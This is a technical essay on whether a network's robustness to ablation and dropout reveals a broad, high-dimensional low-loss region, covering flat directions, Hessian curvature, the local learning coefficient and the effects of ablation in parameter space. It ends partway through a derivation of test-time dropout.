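# Ablation and Dropout Robustness as a Test of Whether a Neural Network's Solution Fills a High-Dimensional Region of Parameter Space

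## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of numbers until the network does its task well. Many different lists work about equally well, but they differ in how much room they leave, meaning how far and in how many independent ways the numbers can change before performance suffers. With some lists, even a slight change ruins performance. Researchers have been interested in this room since the 1990s because it may influence which list training arrives at and how well the finished network handles new data. Measuring it is laborious, but switching off parts of a network and checking whether the rest still works is quick, and a network with plenty of room should, on the face of it, handle that better. Ablation (removing chosen parts) and dropout (removing parts at random) might therefore serve as a quick test for room.

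### A network as a point in parameter space

The numbers in the list are the network's parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between its units. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) trained a small network with two inputs, twenty hidden units and one output to decide whether a point in the plane lies to the right of the vertical axis. The network has 60 weights, not counting constant offsets, with 40 leading into the hidden units and 20 leading out. They deliberately added noise to the data by giving each point a 5 percent chance of carrying the wrong label and shifting its position slightly, so even the best possible rule misclassifies 9.27 percent of points.

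Each setting of the 60 weights is one point in a 60-dimensional parameter space. Each point has a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data, here as a sum of squared differences. A solution is a setting with low loss, together with the way the network computes its answers there. The definition includes the computation because two settings can reach the same loss in quite different ways.

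Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten such networks by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. They trained ten more, from the same starting weights, with a method that also rewards insensitivity to changes in the weights. On new data, the ordinary networks' error was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the unavoidable error, while the others' was at most 0.25 points above it. The networks in the second group relied on a single hidden unit whose output switched steeply with the horizontal coordinate, and the other nineteen units had outputs near zero.

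In the one-switch solution, the weight leading out of each idle unit multiplies a number close to zero, so changing it hardly affects the output. A flat direction is a direction in parameter space along which the loss does not rise, at least near the solution. These weights alone give nineteen directions that are flat or very nearly flat. The low-loss region of a solution is the connected set of parameter settings around it whose loss stays within a stated tolerance of the solution's own. Much of the literature calls this a basin. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a "flat minimum" is slightly stricter because it also requires the settings in the region to produce almost identical outputs.

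A region is high-dimensional when it extends along many independent directions. Such regions occur in large language models as well as in toy networks. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models are more resilient to random changes in their parameters. Performance stays nearly identical inside a region and collapses outside it.

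### Removing units

A unit is any component that an experimenter can remove on its own. In a simple network, it is one neuron. For convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces. Language models allow several choices, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses two of them on the same five models. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 units when the units are attention heads and whole processing blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 when they are individual neurons, so removing one percent of the units is a very different intervention in the two cases.

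Ablating a unit means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Three replacements are common, and they affect the one-switch network differently. Suppose the working unit outputs 0 for points on the left and 1 for points on the right, and each side has the same number of points.

- *Zero ablation* sets the output to 0. The network then treats every point as a left-hand point, which is right half the time and confidently wrong the other half.
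- *Mean ablation* sets the output to its average over the data, about 0.5. A steep switch almost never produces that value, and the network's answer gets stuck halfway.
- *Resample ablation* inserts the value the unit had on some other, randomly drawn input. The network then answers as if it had seen that other point.

All three delete the same information but do different amounts of damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of this damage. The first is deletion, which removes the unit's information about the input. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the inserted value distorts the rest of the network's computation, either because it resembles the value for a different input or because it creates a combination of values that never occurred in training. To isolate the effect of deletion, they search for the constant that does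 the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation.

They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which it has to supply the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. Most of the damage from zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing.

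The ranking does not hold for every network. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less harm than setting them to their mean. This is probably because the units in these networks output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often receive zeros anyway. In some experiments the choice makes little difference to the conclusion. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means, and their findings held. Still, a statement that a network "tolerates ablation" is incomplete without the replacement value.

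Dropout removes each unit at random with probability p. A mask is the list of which units stay and which are removed. The outputs of the remaining units are multiplied by 1/(1−p), which keeps each unit's average contribution the same over many masks. When dropout is used in training, a new mask is drawn at every step, so the weights have to work under all of them. Test-time dropout applies the same operation to a trained network without any further learning, whereas dropout in training changes the solution itself. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), for example, reports that networks trained with dropout reach flatter minima.

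An ablation curve plots a network's performance against the fraction of its units removed. It starts at the intact network's performance and falls to chance once every unit is gone. A network is robust to removal if its curve stays high until a large fraction of its units has been removed.

### Three steps, each of which can fail

1. A large low-loss region contains many parameter settings at which the network works.
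2. Removing a unit is a move from one parameter setting to another.
3. The move is therefore more likely to end at a working setting when the solution sits in a large region than when it sits in a narrow one.

If all three hold, robustness to removal is evidence of a large region.

The first step can be true only once "large" is defined. A region can be large because it extends in many directions or because it extends very far in a few. A region's size also depends on the tolerance, and with a generous enough tolerance almost any solution sits in a large region. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022) points out that the sets of parameter settings with exactly minimal loss generally extend to infinity, so their literal volume means little until one limits or weights the range of the parameters. He preferred to count dimensions instead.

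The second step is easy to verify for zero ablation in the small network. Silencing a hidden unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weight to zero, which is a specific point in parameter space. No single setting of the weights reproduces resample ablation, because the inserted value changes from one input to the next. Flatness also usually describes the region close to a solution, whereas deleting a unit can move the parameters far from it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived their flatness conditions from a linear approximation, which is accurate only for weight changes small enough that the network's output responds almost linearly.

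The argument depends most on the third step, which is also the most open to objection. Removing a unit does not move the network in a random direction, but this step treats the move as roughly a random draw, more likely to land in a large region than a small one. The small network has 60 dimensions and only twenty single-unit removals, each of which sets one particular weight to zero.

A second network could have twenty hidden units that are all copies of the one-switch network's switch, each contributing a twentieth of the output. This network has redundancy, meaning that several units make the same contribution, so no single one is needed. Both networks have nineteen flat directions among their twenty outgoing weights. In the one-switch network, the nineteen idle weights can change freely. In the redundant network, any change that keeps the sum of the twenty weights constant leaves the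 output the same, and there are nineteen independent changes of this kind.

The two networks nonetheless respond differently when units are removed. Removing any one unit shrinks the redundant network's output by 5 percent. In the first network, nineteen of the twenty units can be removed individually with no effect, but removing the other one destroys the solution. Under test-time dropout with p = 0.5, half of all masks delete the first network's only working switch, while roughly three masks in four leave the redundant network's output within 20 percent of its old size. So the number of flat directions, at least among these weights, does not predict which network survives, because their orientation relative to the units also matters.

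### Why a cheap test would be useful

The size of the region matters partly because it may affect which solution training finds. Gradient descent seems more likely to reach a large region, and *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024) says that greater volume implies a higher probability that training lands there. If that is right, knowing what makes regions large would help predict what kind of solution a network will learn. But in a comment on Hebbar's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the empirical support he knew of had not seemed conclusive to him. Hebbar's own trials, with about 20 parameters and four training examples, did not support the idea either, since the dimension of a solution set was not a good predictor of which solution training found.

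Generalisation, meaning performance on data the network has not trained on, is the older reason. Weights in a large region do not need precise values, so they take fewer bits to describe. According to the minimum description length principle, a model with a shorter description that still fits the data should overfit less. The small network's results are consistent with this, but Morcos and colleagues acknowledge work showing that sharp minima can also generalise well.

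A region of parameter space is hard to measure directly because it has so many dimensions. The standard local description is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in each principal direction. This matrix has 3,600 entries for a network with 60 weights and a billion billion for one with a billion weights. Approximations avoid writing out the whole matrix, but curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) recounts that such rescalings alter any measure derived only from the Hessian, even though generalisation stays the same.

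Zero ablation avoids that problem because a silenced unit contributes nothing, however its weights were scaled. But some curvature measures change when the function does not, so ablation cannot agree with all of them. Another measure of the region is the local learning coefficient, an exponent that describes how fast the region's volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares a refined version of this coefficient with zero, mean and resample ablation.

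Removing units requires no derivatives. An experimenter runs the network with some units turned off and records the score. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a few points on the ablation curve, or even one, might indicate with little compute when to stop training or which training settings to prefer.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a large connected region of low error goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), the conference version of their 1997 article. In the 1997 article, they already connect flatness to robustness, calling their first flatness condition a "fault tolerance condition" and citing earlier work on networks that withstand damage. However, the faults they considered were small errors in the weights, and their method tended to prune units, which leaves little redundancy.

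Morcos and colleagues connected flat minima to ablation in 2018. They found that as units were removed, networks that had memorised random labels broke down sooner than networks that had learned real structure. In discussing how this fit with earlier research, they added that flat minima should correspond to solutions in which disturbing a single unit, or a single combination of units, has little effect on the output. Their experiments related unit removal to generalisation and did not measure the region of parameter space that a solution fills.

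In 2022 several writers on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked what makes a region broad. Hebbar treated each training example as a constraint that fixes one output and so usually removes one dimension of freedom. A network with 60 parameters and ten training examples therefore has at least 50 dimensions in which its parameters can vary. More dimensions remain when the constraints overlap, which Hebbar argued tends to happen when the network discards information that distinguishes one input from another.

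*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects posts by a team that approached the question through modularity, the degree to which a network divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. The team predicted that modular solutions would on average sit in broader regions. The intuition is that the parameters inside a module can take any configuration that preserves the module's output. This is incomplete, because an undivided network can also rearrange its parameters while preserving its output, and it is not obvious that two half-sized modules together have more freedom to do so.

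One of the ten experiments that the team proposed to other researchers would test the prediction directly. It involves training convolutional networks until they make no errors on the training data, sorting the solutions by how modular they are, changing all the parameters of each slightly, and recording how quickly the loss rises. The team reported that its own trials on simple networks seemed to support the prediction, and asked for replications. It also warned that different measures of modularity gave conflicting results for the same network, which makes the sorting uncertain. The proposal did not include removing units. Doing that as well, on the same set of networks, would test the third step of the hypothesis directly.

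## What it means for a solution to fill a high-dimensional region

A low-loss region can be large in the sense that it has many flat directions, low curvature in the other directions, or a large volume. These properties often occur together, but not always. For example, with three parameters, a needle-shaped region has one flat direction and steep sides, while a ball-shaped region has no flat direction but may have far more volume. Each property has its own measure, and the measures fail in different cases.

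### Counting flat directions

Hebbar's rule is that each training example usually removes one dimension of freedom. It follows from counting equations for a network with N parameters, a single output number and n training inputs. For input i, the gradient gᵢ lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes. A small step δ in parameter space changes that output by about the dot product gᵢ·δ. To first order, the output stays the same if gᵢ·δ = 0, which is one linear equation in the N entries of δ. The n inputs give n such equations, which leave at least N − n independent directions in which no training output changes. Hebbar uses the term "behaviour manifold" for a set of parameter settings that give the same outputs on all the training inputs. If those outputs are correct, every point on the manifold is a solution.

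When some of the equations follow from the others, so that the n gradients span only r dimensions, N − r directions are flat to first order. This can happen when the network discards information. Suppose m different inputs produce identical activations in some middle layer. The rest of the computation is then the same for all of them, so their gradients agree in the entries for later parameters and can differ only in the entries for earlier parameters. If there are fewer than m − 1 earlier parameters, the m gradients must be linearly dependent.

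The number N − n is the same for every solution of a given network on a given dataset, so solutions can differ only in how many extra flat directions they have from dependent gradients. N − n is also uninformative when there are more training outputs than parameters, which is common. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model with about 3.4 million parameters, trained on about 5 billion tokens (word fragments). N − n is far below zero for this model, so any flat direction must come from dependent gradients.

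Training also doesn't seem to favour the extra directions, at least in tiny networks. In further trials on very small datasets, Hebbar found that the more surplus parameters a network had, the less often training ended at a solution with dependent gradients. He guessed that regions that are less flat become more available as the network grows. If so, the number of regions of each kind matters as well as their size.

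The count also has a more technical weakness. Spencer Becker-Kahn, commenting on Hebbar's post, identified the count as a case of the submersion theorem, a standard result about smooth functions. The theorem guarantees a smooth surface of N − n dimensions only where the gradients are independent. Otherwise, a direction that is flat to first order may not be flat at higher orders.

Hebbar gives an example in a footnote, which can be made concrete with numbers. Suppose a model has three parameters and two training inputs. Its output on the first input is the squared distance of the parameters from (−1, 0, 0), and its output on the second is the squared distance from (1, 0, 0). Both targets are 1. At the origin both outputs are correct and the gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), which span one dimension, so the count gives two flat directions. But the settings that get the first output right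 form a sphere, those that get the second right form another, and the spheres touch only at the origin, so any move away from the origin raises the loss. Along the two supposedly flat directions, the loss rises slowly at first, with the fourth power of the distance.

Hebbar sets such points aside because they occupy a vanishing share of parameter space. Lau and colleagues consider degenerate points in general important because, in the theory they use, the geometry around these rare points determines how learning behaves when there is a lot of data.

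### Curvature at a perfect fit

The output gradients also determine the Hessian. Write the loss as L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where f(xᵢ) is the output on input i and yᵢ is its target. Differentiating twice gives

H = Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∇²f(xᵢ),

where gᵢgᵢᵀ is the N-by-N table of products of the entries of gᵢ, and ∇²f(xᵢ) is the table of second derivatives of the output. At zero loss every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero and the second sum disappears. The curvature along a direction δ of length 1 is then Σ (gᵢ·δ)², which is zero exactly when δ changes no training output to first order. So the Hessian has r positive eigenvalues and N − r zeros, in agreement with the count.

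A model with three parameters is small enough to work through:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁·x + θ₂·cos x.

The model's output gradient is (1, x, cos x), so each entry of H is the sum over the training inputs of 1, x, cos x, x², x·cos x or cos² x. For the inputs −π, 0 and π, the rows of H are (3, 0, −1), (0, 2π², 0) and (−1, 0, 3). The curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of H, are about 19.7, 4 and 2. All three are positive, so no direction is flat.

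If the inputs are instead −π/2, π/2 and 3π/2, the cosine is zero at all three, so the last entry of every gradient is zero and the curvatures become about 28.0, 2.1 and 0. N − n is zero for both datasets, but the second leaves one flat direction because θ₂ has no effect on any training output. θ₂ would affect the output at a new input, so moving along a direction that is flat on the training data can greatly change behaviour on other inputs.

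This model is unusually simple because its gradient does not depend on the parameters. Every solution therefore has the same Hessian, and a flat direction stays flat at any distance. In a neural network, the gradient changes from one solution to the next, so one solution can sit in a larger region than another.

Becker-Kahn objected that the step from outputs to loss needs more care than Hebbar had given it. The formula assumes that the loss is squared or something close to it, and that the second sum vanishes. Hebbar agreed that the second sum can be nonzero at a local minimum where the network still makes errors, and he restricted the claim to perfect fits, which covers regression with enough parameters. He mostly set aside classification, where the loss may approach its lowest value only as the parameters go to infinity.

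### How fast the volume shrinks

Neither the number of flat directions nor the curvatures alone determines the volume. Another commenter on Hebbar's post pointed out that a direction that is not flat may be extremely steep or half as wide as the parameter's whole plausible range, and that the volume differs enormously between the two cases.

When every curvature is positive, the region within tolerance ε is roughly an ellipsoid, with volume proportional to ε^(N/2) divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures. If any curvature is zero, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, stress that degenerate minima of this kind are inherent to neural networks, so researchers need another way to measure volume there.

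The local learning coefficient comes from the general version of that formula. Lau and colleagues consider all parameter settings in a small ball around a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks to zero, the volume V of this set follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The loss here is the average over all possible data, which the training loss approximates. If m = 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so a lower λ means more of the region remains. λ is N/2 when all N curvatures are positive, and r/2 when r are positive and all other directions are exactly flat, so 2λ works as an effective number of constrained dimensions.

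Three example losses show what the exponent adds. Each depends on two parameters, a and b, that range from −1 to 1, so the box of allowed values has area 4.

| Loss | Curvatures at the origin | Area at ε = 10⁻² | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 1 |
| a² | 2 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.0040 | ½ |
| a²b² | 0 and 0 | 1.32 | 0.22 | 0.032 | ½ |

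For a² + b² the region is a disc of area πε. For a² it is a strip of width 2√ε that crosses the whole box and has area 4√ε. For a²b² it is the set where |ab| ≤ √ε, a cross whose arms lie along the two axes and get thinner towards the edges of the box. Its area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ log 1/ε).

The Hessian of the third loss is zero at the origin, so counting flat directions gives two. But the exponent is ½, the same as for a single flat direction, because the loss stays constant along either axis but rises along the diagonals. If both directions were truly flat, the volume wouldn't shrink at all and the exponent would be 0. The crossing still increases the volume through the logarithm (here m = 2), and at ε = 10⁻⁴ the area is more than five times that of the strip.

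This is also the loss of the simplest network with a hidden unit. If a is the weight into the unit and b the weight out of it, the network outputs abx for an input x. When the correct output is always 0, the squared error is a²b² up to a constant factor.

The exponent λ can also distinguish losses that have the same Hessian at a minimum. For a product of even powers, λ is one divided by the largest power, and m is the number of factors with that power. Lau and colleagues use the example a²b⁴, whose exponent is ¼. With a single parameter w, the losses w⁴, w⁶ and w⁸ all have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their exponents are ¼, ⅙ and ⅛.

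The coefficient matters in theory because it affects how a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings, weighs one region against another. With n training examples, a region's score is approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the loss per example and λ is the coefficient, and the learner favors regions with lower scores. At n = 10,000, a solution whose coefficient is lower by 10 can have a loss about 0.009 higher per example and still score equally well. Lau and colleagues suspect that ordinary gradient descent has a similar bias, but no one has proved it.

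A low coefficient does not by itself mean that the network has learned something simple. Lau and colleagues blend two functions in a model with a single parameter w, giving the identity weight w⁸ and a random lookup table weight 1 − w⁸. The lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16, while the identity has a coefficient of ½. They call the example contrived, since a network's weights do more than blend ready-made functions. Still, the example shows that the size of a region can't be treated as a measure of simplicity without further evidence about the kind of network.

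### Estimating the coefficient

Computing λ exactly requires new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers, and for most networks that is intractable. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the parameters wander around the solution w* and recording how much the loss rises on average. They draw parameter settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours low loss, with β setting how strongly. The second acts as a tether to the solution, and γ is its strength. The estimate is

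λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

Leaving out the tether makes it easier to see why this works. If the volume within tolerance ε grows as ε^λ, the volume at an excess loss of about ε grows as ε^(λ−1). Weighting each level by exp(−nβε) and averaging gives a mean excess loss of exactly λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

Lau and colleagues draw the settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step, the sampler moves the parameters slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly towards w*, and adds random noise. Early draws have not yet spread out, so the experimenter discards them.

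Lau and colleagues could check the method on large models only in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, and whose coefficients are known. The estimates matched the known values closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For an image classifier with 1.9 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits, the estimate was around 1,000. A loss with 2,000 curved directions and all the rest flat would have the same coefficient. In ResNet18, a larger image network, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each produced lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The true coefficients of these two image networks are unknown, so Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences between similar models.

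The estimate is sensitive to its settings. If the steps are too small, the parameters do not spread out and the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large inflate it or make the calculation diverge. The estimate can also be negative if the parameters drift to somewhere with lower loss than w*. A tighter tether prevents this but may overwhelm the effect of the loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight separate runs of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, and chose the settings from a sweep. Estimation took about an hour on a specialised chip for each training run studied.

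Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers against exact values of the coefficient. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest coefficient among all of a network's perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound for the solution sampled. On Hitchcock and Hoogland's harder test, plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. It underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, which have the most extended regions. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts its step size to each parameter, did best overall, though it overestimated the coefficient at less degenerate solutions.

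In a small language model where the correct value is not known, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. The adaptive version failed visibly when its steps were too large, which Hitchcock and Hoogland consider an advantage.

There is no proof that any of these samplers should work here. The standard guarantees require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. In a two-layer deep linear network, the loss is a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient grows with the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the samplers' success near a solution as an open theoretical problem.

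### Rescaling the weights

The best-known objection to measuring flatness comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). It relies on the fact that weights in a ReLU network can be rescaled by any positive factor α without changing the network's function.

The two-weight network with output abx shows how rescaling the weights affects curvature. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² and every point with ab = 1 is a solution. The curvatures at such a point are a² + b² and 0. The larger one is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the second solution looks about fifty times sharper even though the network computes the same function at both points.

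Dinh and colleagues prove this in general. Rescaling turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, and any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily high curvature. In deep networks, rescaling can make many curvatures large at once. Another common measure of sharpness, the worst loss within a fixed distance of the solution, also fails, because rescaling can bring one layer's weights so close to zero that a small step sets them to zero.

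Total volume fails in the opposite way. The band around the curve ab = 1 has infinite area for any tolerance. Dinh and colleagues show that in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the region around every minimum also has infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros. Total volume therefore can't distinguish between these minima.

Reparameterization does not change the number of flat directions, because multiplying the Hessian by an invertible matrix on both sides cannot change how many of its eigenvalues are zero. The two-weight network has one flat direction everywhere on the curve.

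Several replies try to defend curvature as a measure of flatness. According to *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020), rescaling whole layers cannot change the ratio between curvatures within one layer, so some sharp minima cannot be made flat. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual neurons can change those ratios. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (2019) proposes a measure that such rescaling does not change. Even this measure would not answer Dinh and colleagues' wider point that the same functions can be described with different parameters, and that a general change of parameters can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp.

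The LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters. Such a change stretches or squeezes small volumes, but near the solution the scaling factors stay between two fixed positive numbers, so they affect the constant c but not the exponent λ. Lau and colleagues note that this holds only in the limit of small tolerance, because the volume at any particular tolerance does change.

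This invariance doesn't carry over automatically to the estimate either. The estimate stayed constant when the layers of small ReLU networks were rescaled over eight orders of magnitude, but only after the sampler was given a correction matrix set by hand from the known scaling factor α. Without that matrix, the sampler would have needed impractically small steps. In practice α is unknown, and the sampler would have to estimate the correction as it runs.

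### Whether the theory describes real networks

Becker-Kahn also objected more broadly that the Hessian derivations use nothing specific to neural networks. They are a few lines of calculus that hold for almost any smooth function, and he would be surprised if they yielded a substantial fact about deep learning. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only preparation for the link with discarded information. Becker-Kahn doubted that link too, because saying that a network cannot distinguish some inputs is close to restating that their gradients are dependent. His criticism doesn't make the count wrong, but it does mean that the count alone cannot explain why training is more likely to reach one solution than another.

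*Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a forum post, gives a different reason for giving up on the Hessian. The loss contributes only how far the outputs are from their targets, and the interesting information is in the output gradients. The neural tangent kernel, which researchers use to model generalisation, is a table of the products gᵢ·gⱼ of these gradients for every pair of training inputs. At a perfect fit under squared loss, this table and the Hessian have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so curvature summarises the table but leaves out which inputs the network treats alike.

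A reply to the post defends the broad idea of flatness but bases it on singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the LLC, instead of the Hessian. It also claims that in practice the theory's limiting behaviour appears with as few as 200 data points.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorems but disputes that the limit is relevant to realistic networks. He argues that the amount of data needed to guarantee the predictions could, in the worst case, be exponential in a network's very large number of parameters. He also argues that exact degeneracy is fragile. For example, adding 10⁻⁶·(a² + b²) to the loss a²b² barely changes the area at a tolerance of 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴, but it makes both curvatures at the origin positive and raises the exponent in the limit from ½ to 1. Real data and architectures contain many small imperfections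 like this one.

Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory fails. The first is networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), where a different theory correctly predicts the volume-like quantity. Each neuron contributes its own share, and no single degenerate point dominates. The second is approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. The theory gives a clean answer if some of the matrix's strengths (singular values) are exactly zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest. Measured singular values instead decrease gradually, and treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong prediction. He outlines both arguments but has yet to write up much of the mathematics.

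He still values the estimator as a measure of how the loss responds to noise of a given strength. This fits how researchers use it. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), they often choose values of β other than the theoretical 1/log n because the sampler behaves better there. Even at the theoretical value, the tolerance is not tiny. For the digit classifier, with 60,000 training images, nβ is about 5,450, so an estimate of 1,000 means that the loss of the draws averages 0.18 above the solution's.

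The apparent exponent can depend on that scale. For a²b², the areas at tolerances of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ give an exponent of 0.39, and those at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ give 0.43, while the true value is 0.5. An LLC estimate should therefore be reported with its value of nβ, because estimates made at different values may differ even for the same region.

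## What removing a unit does in parameter space

A removal test samples the low-loss region at specific points, which are easy to write down. Suppose unit i outputs hᵢ(x) on input x. The next layer receives the sum v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … plus a constant bias b, where vᵢ lists the weights from unit i to each unit it feeds. Removing a unit changes these weights by a known amount, so one can compare the resulting damage with the curvature of the loss in the same directions.

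### Zero ablation

Zero ablation moves the network to the point where the unit's outgoing weights vᵢ are zero and all other parameters keep their values. The length of this move is |vᵢ|, the square root of the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The trained values of these weights determine both the length and the direction of the move.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, remove a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero. A ReLU unit then outputs zero on every input, which has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. The length of this move depends on the incoming weights, so it may be much longer or shorter than |vᵢ|. The loss is still the same at each fraction of the way along both paths, because halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias halves its output, which has the same effect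 as halving its outgoing weights.

To estimate what a move costs, let δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the loss and H the Hessian. The loss rises by about g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, and g is zero at a minimum. Setting δ = −vᵢ for the outgoing weights of unit i gives

cost of removing unit i ≈ ½ vᵢᵀHᵢᵢvᵢ,

where Hᵢᵢ is the block of the Hessian that covers those weights. A unit is cheap to remove if its outgoing weights are small or if the loss is nearly flat in their direction.

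This formula extends one from early work on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla estimated how much deleting a single weight would raise the loss as half the loss's curvature along that weight times the weight's square. In a network that reads handwritten digits, deleting the weights with the lowest estimated increase first raised the training loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the loss too much for its curve to fit on the same plot.

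Le Cun and colleagues estimated the effect of several deletions at once by adding up the increases in error expected from each one alone. This leaves out the cross-terms, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on changes in another. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found many large cross-terms in every problem they studied. In a nine-weight network that computes XOR, leaving them out led to the deletion of a weight that the network could not do without, even after retraining.

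Cross-terms also matter when whole units are removed. Removing a set of units raises the loss by about ½ Σ vᵢᵀHᵢⱼvⱼ, summed over all pairs i and j in the set, where Hᵢⱼ contains the cross-terms between the outgoing weights of units i and j. If two units make identical contributions, removing both raises the loss four times as much as removing one.

Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to best compensate for the deletion. The estimated increase in loss is then w²/(2[H⁻¹]), where w is the deleted weight and [H⁻¹] is its diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. This is never larger than the estimate for deletion alone, because the method can leave the other weights unchanged. A small increase after adjustment means that some nearby setting without the weight works, whereas ablation tests only the setting where the other weights stay the same.

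### Mean and resample ablation

Under mean ablation, the next layer receives the constant μᵢvᵢ from the unit, where μᵢ is the average of hᵢ(x). If the next layer has a bias b, setting vᵢ to zero and adding μᵢvᵢ to b has the same effect, so mean ablation is also a move to a single point, at a distance of |vᵢ|·√(1 + μᵢ²). Optimal ablation works the same way, with a different constant in place of μᵢ.

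Resample ablation does not correspond to a single point in parameter space, because the inserted value hᵢ(x′) comes from a different input x′ each time. For a fixed x′, the value is constant, and the ablation is equivalent to moving the network to the point where vᵢ is replaced with 0 and the bias b with b + hᵢ(x′)vᵢ.

If the experimenter draws x′ independently of x, the average loss under resampling is still an average of ordinary losses, taken over a line of points that differ only in their bias. This is no longer true when the experimenter pairs each input with a particular replacement, such as the same sentence with a different name, because the loss at each point then covers only some of the inputs.

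The three costs have simple formulas for a unit that feeds the output directly through a single weight v. Suppose the network fits the data perfectly and the loss is the average squared error, with no factor of ½. Writing E for the average over the data and Var for the variance:

- Zero ablation costs v²·E[h²].
- Mean ablation costs v²·Var(h).
- Resample ablation costs 2v²·Var(h), because the inserted value and the correct one vary independently.

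For a switch that outputs 0 or 1 equally often, with v = 1, the damage is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The differences are much larger for a unit whose output averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, where the damage is 101v² from zero ablation and v² from mean ablation. Almost all the damage from zero ablation then comes from losing a constant that the bias could have supplied.

In this setting, mean ablation cannot increase the loss more than zero ablation does. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation reduced accuracy more than zero ablation in convolutional networks, but the formulas do not apply there because they describe loss rather than accuracy, and most of the units fed further nonlinear layers.

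### Test-time dropout

Dropout changes vᵢ by −vᵢ if the mask removes unit i and, because of the rescaling, by +vᵢ·p/(1−p) if the unit stays. The average change is zero:

p·(−1) + (1−p)·p/(1−p) = 0.

The average of its square, in units of vᵢ², is

p·1 + (1−p)·(p/(1−p))² = p/(1−p).

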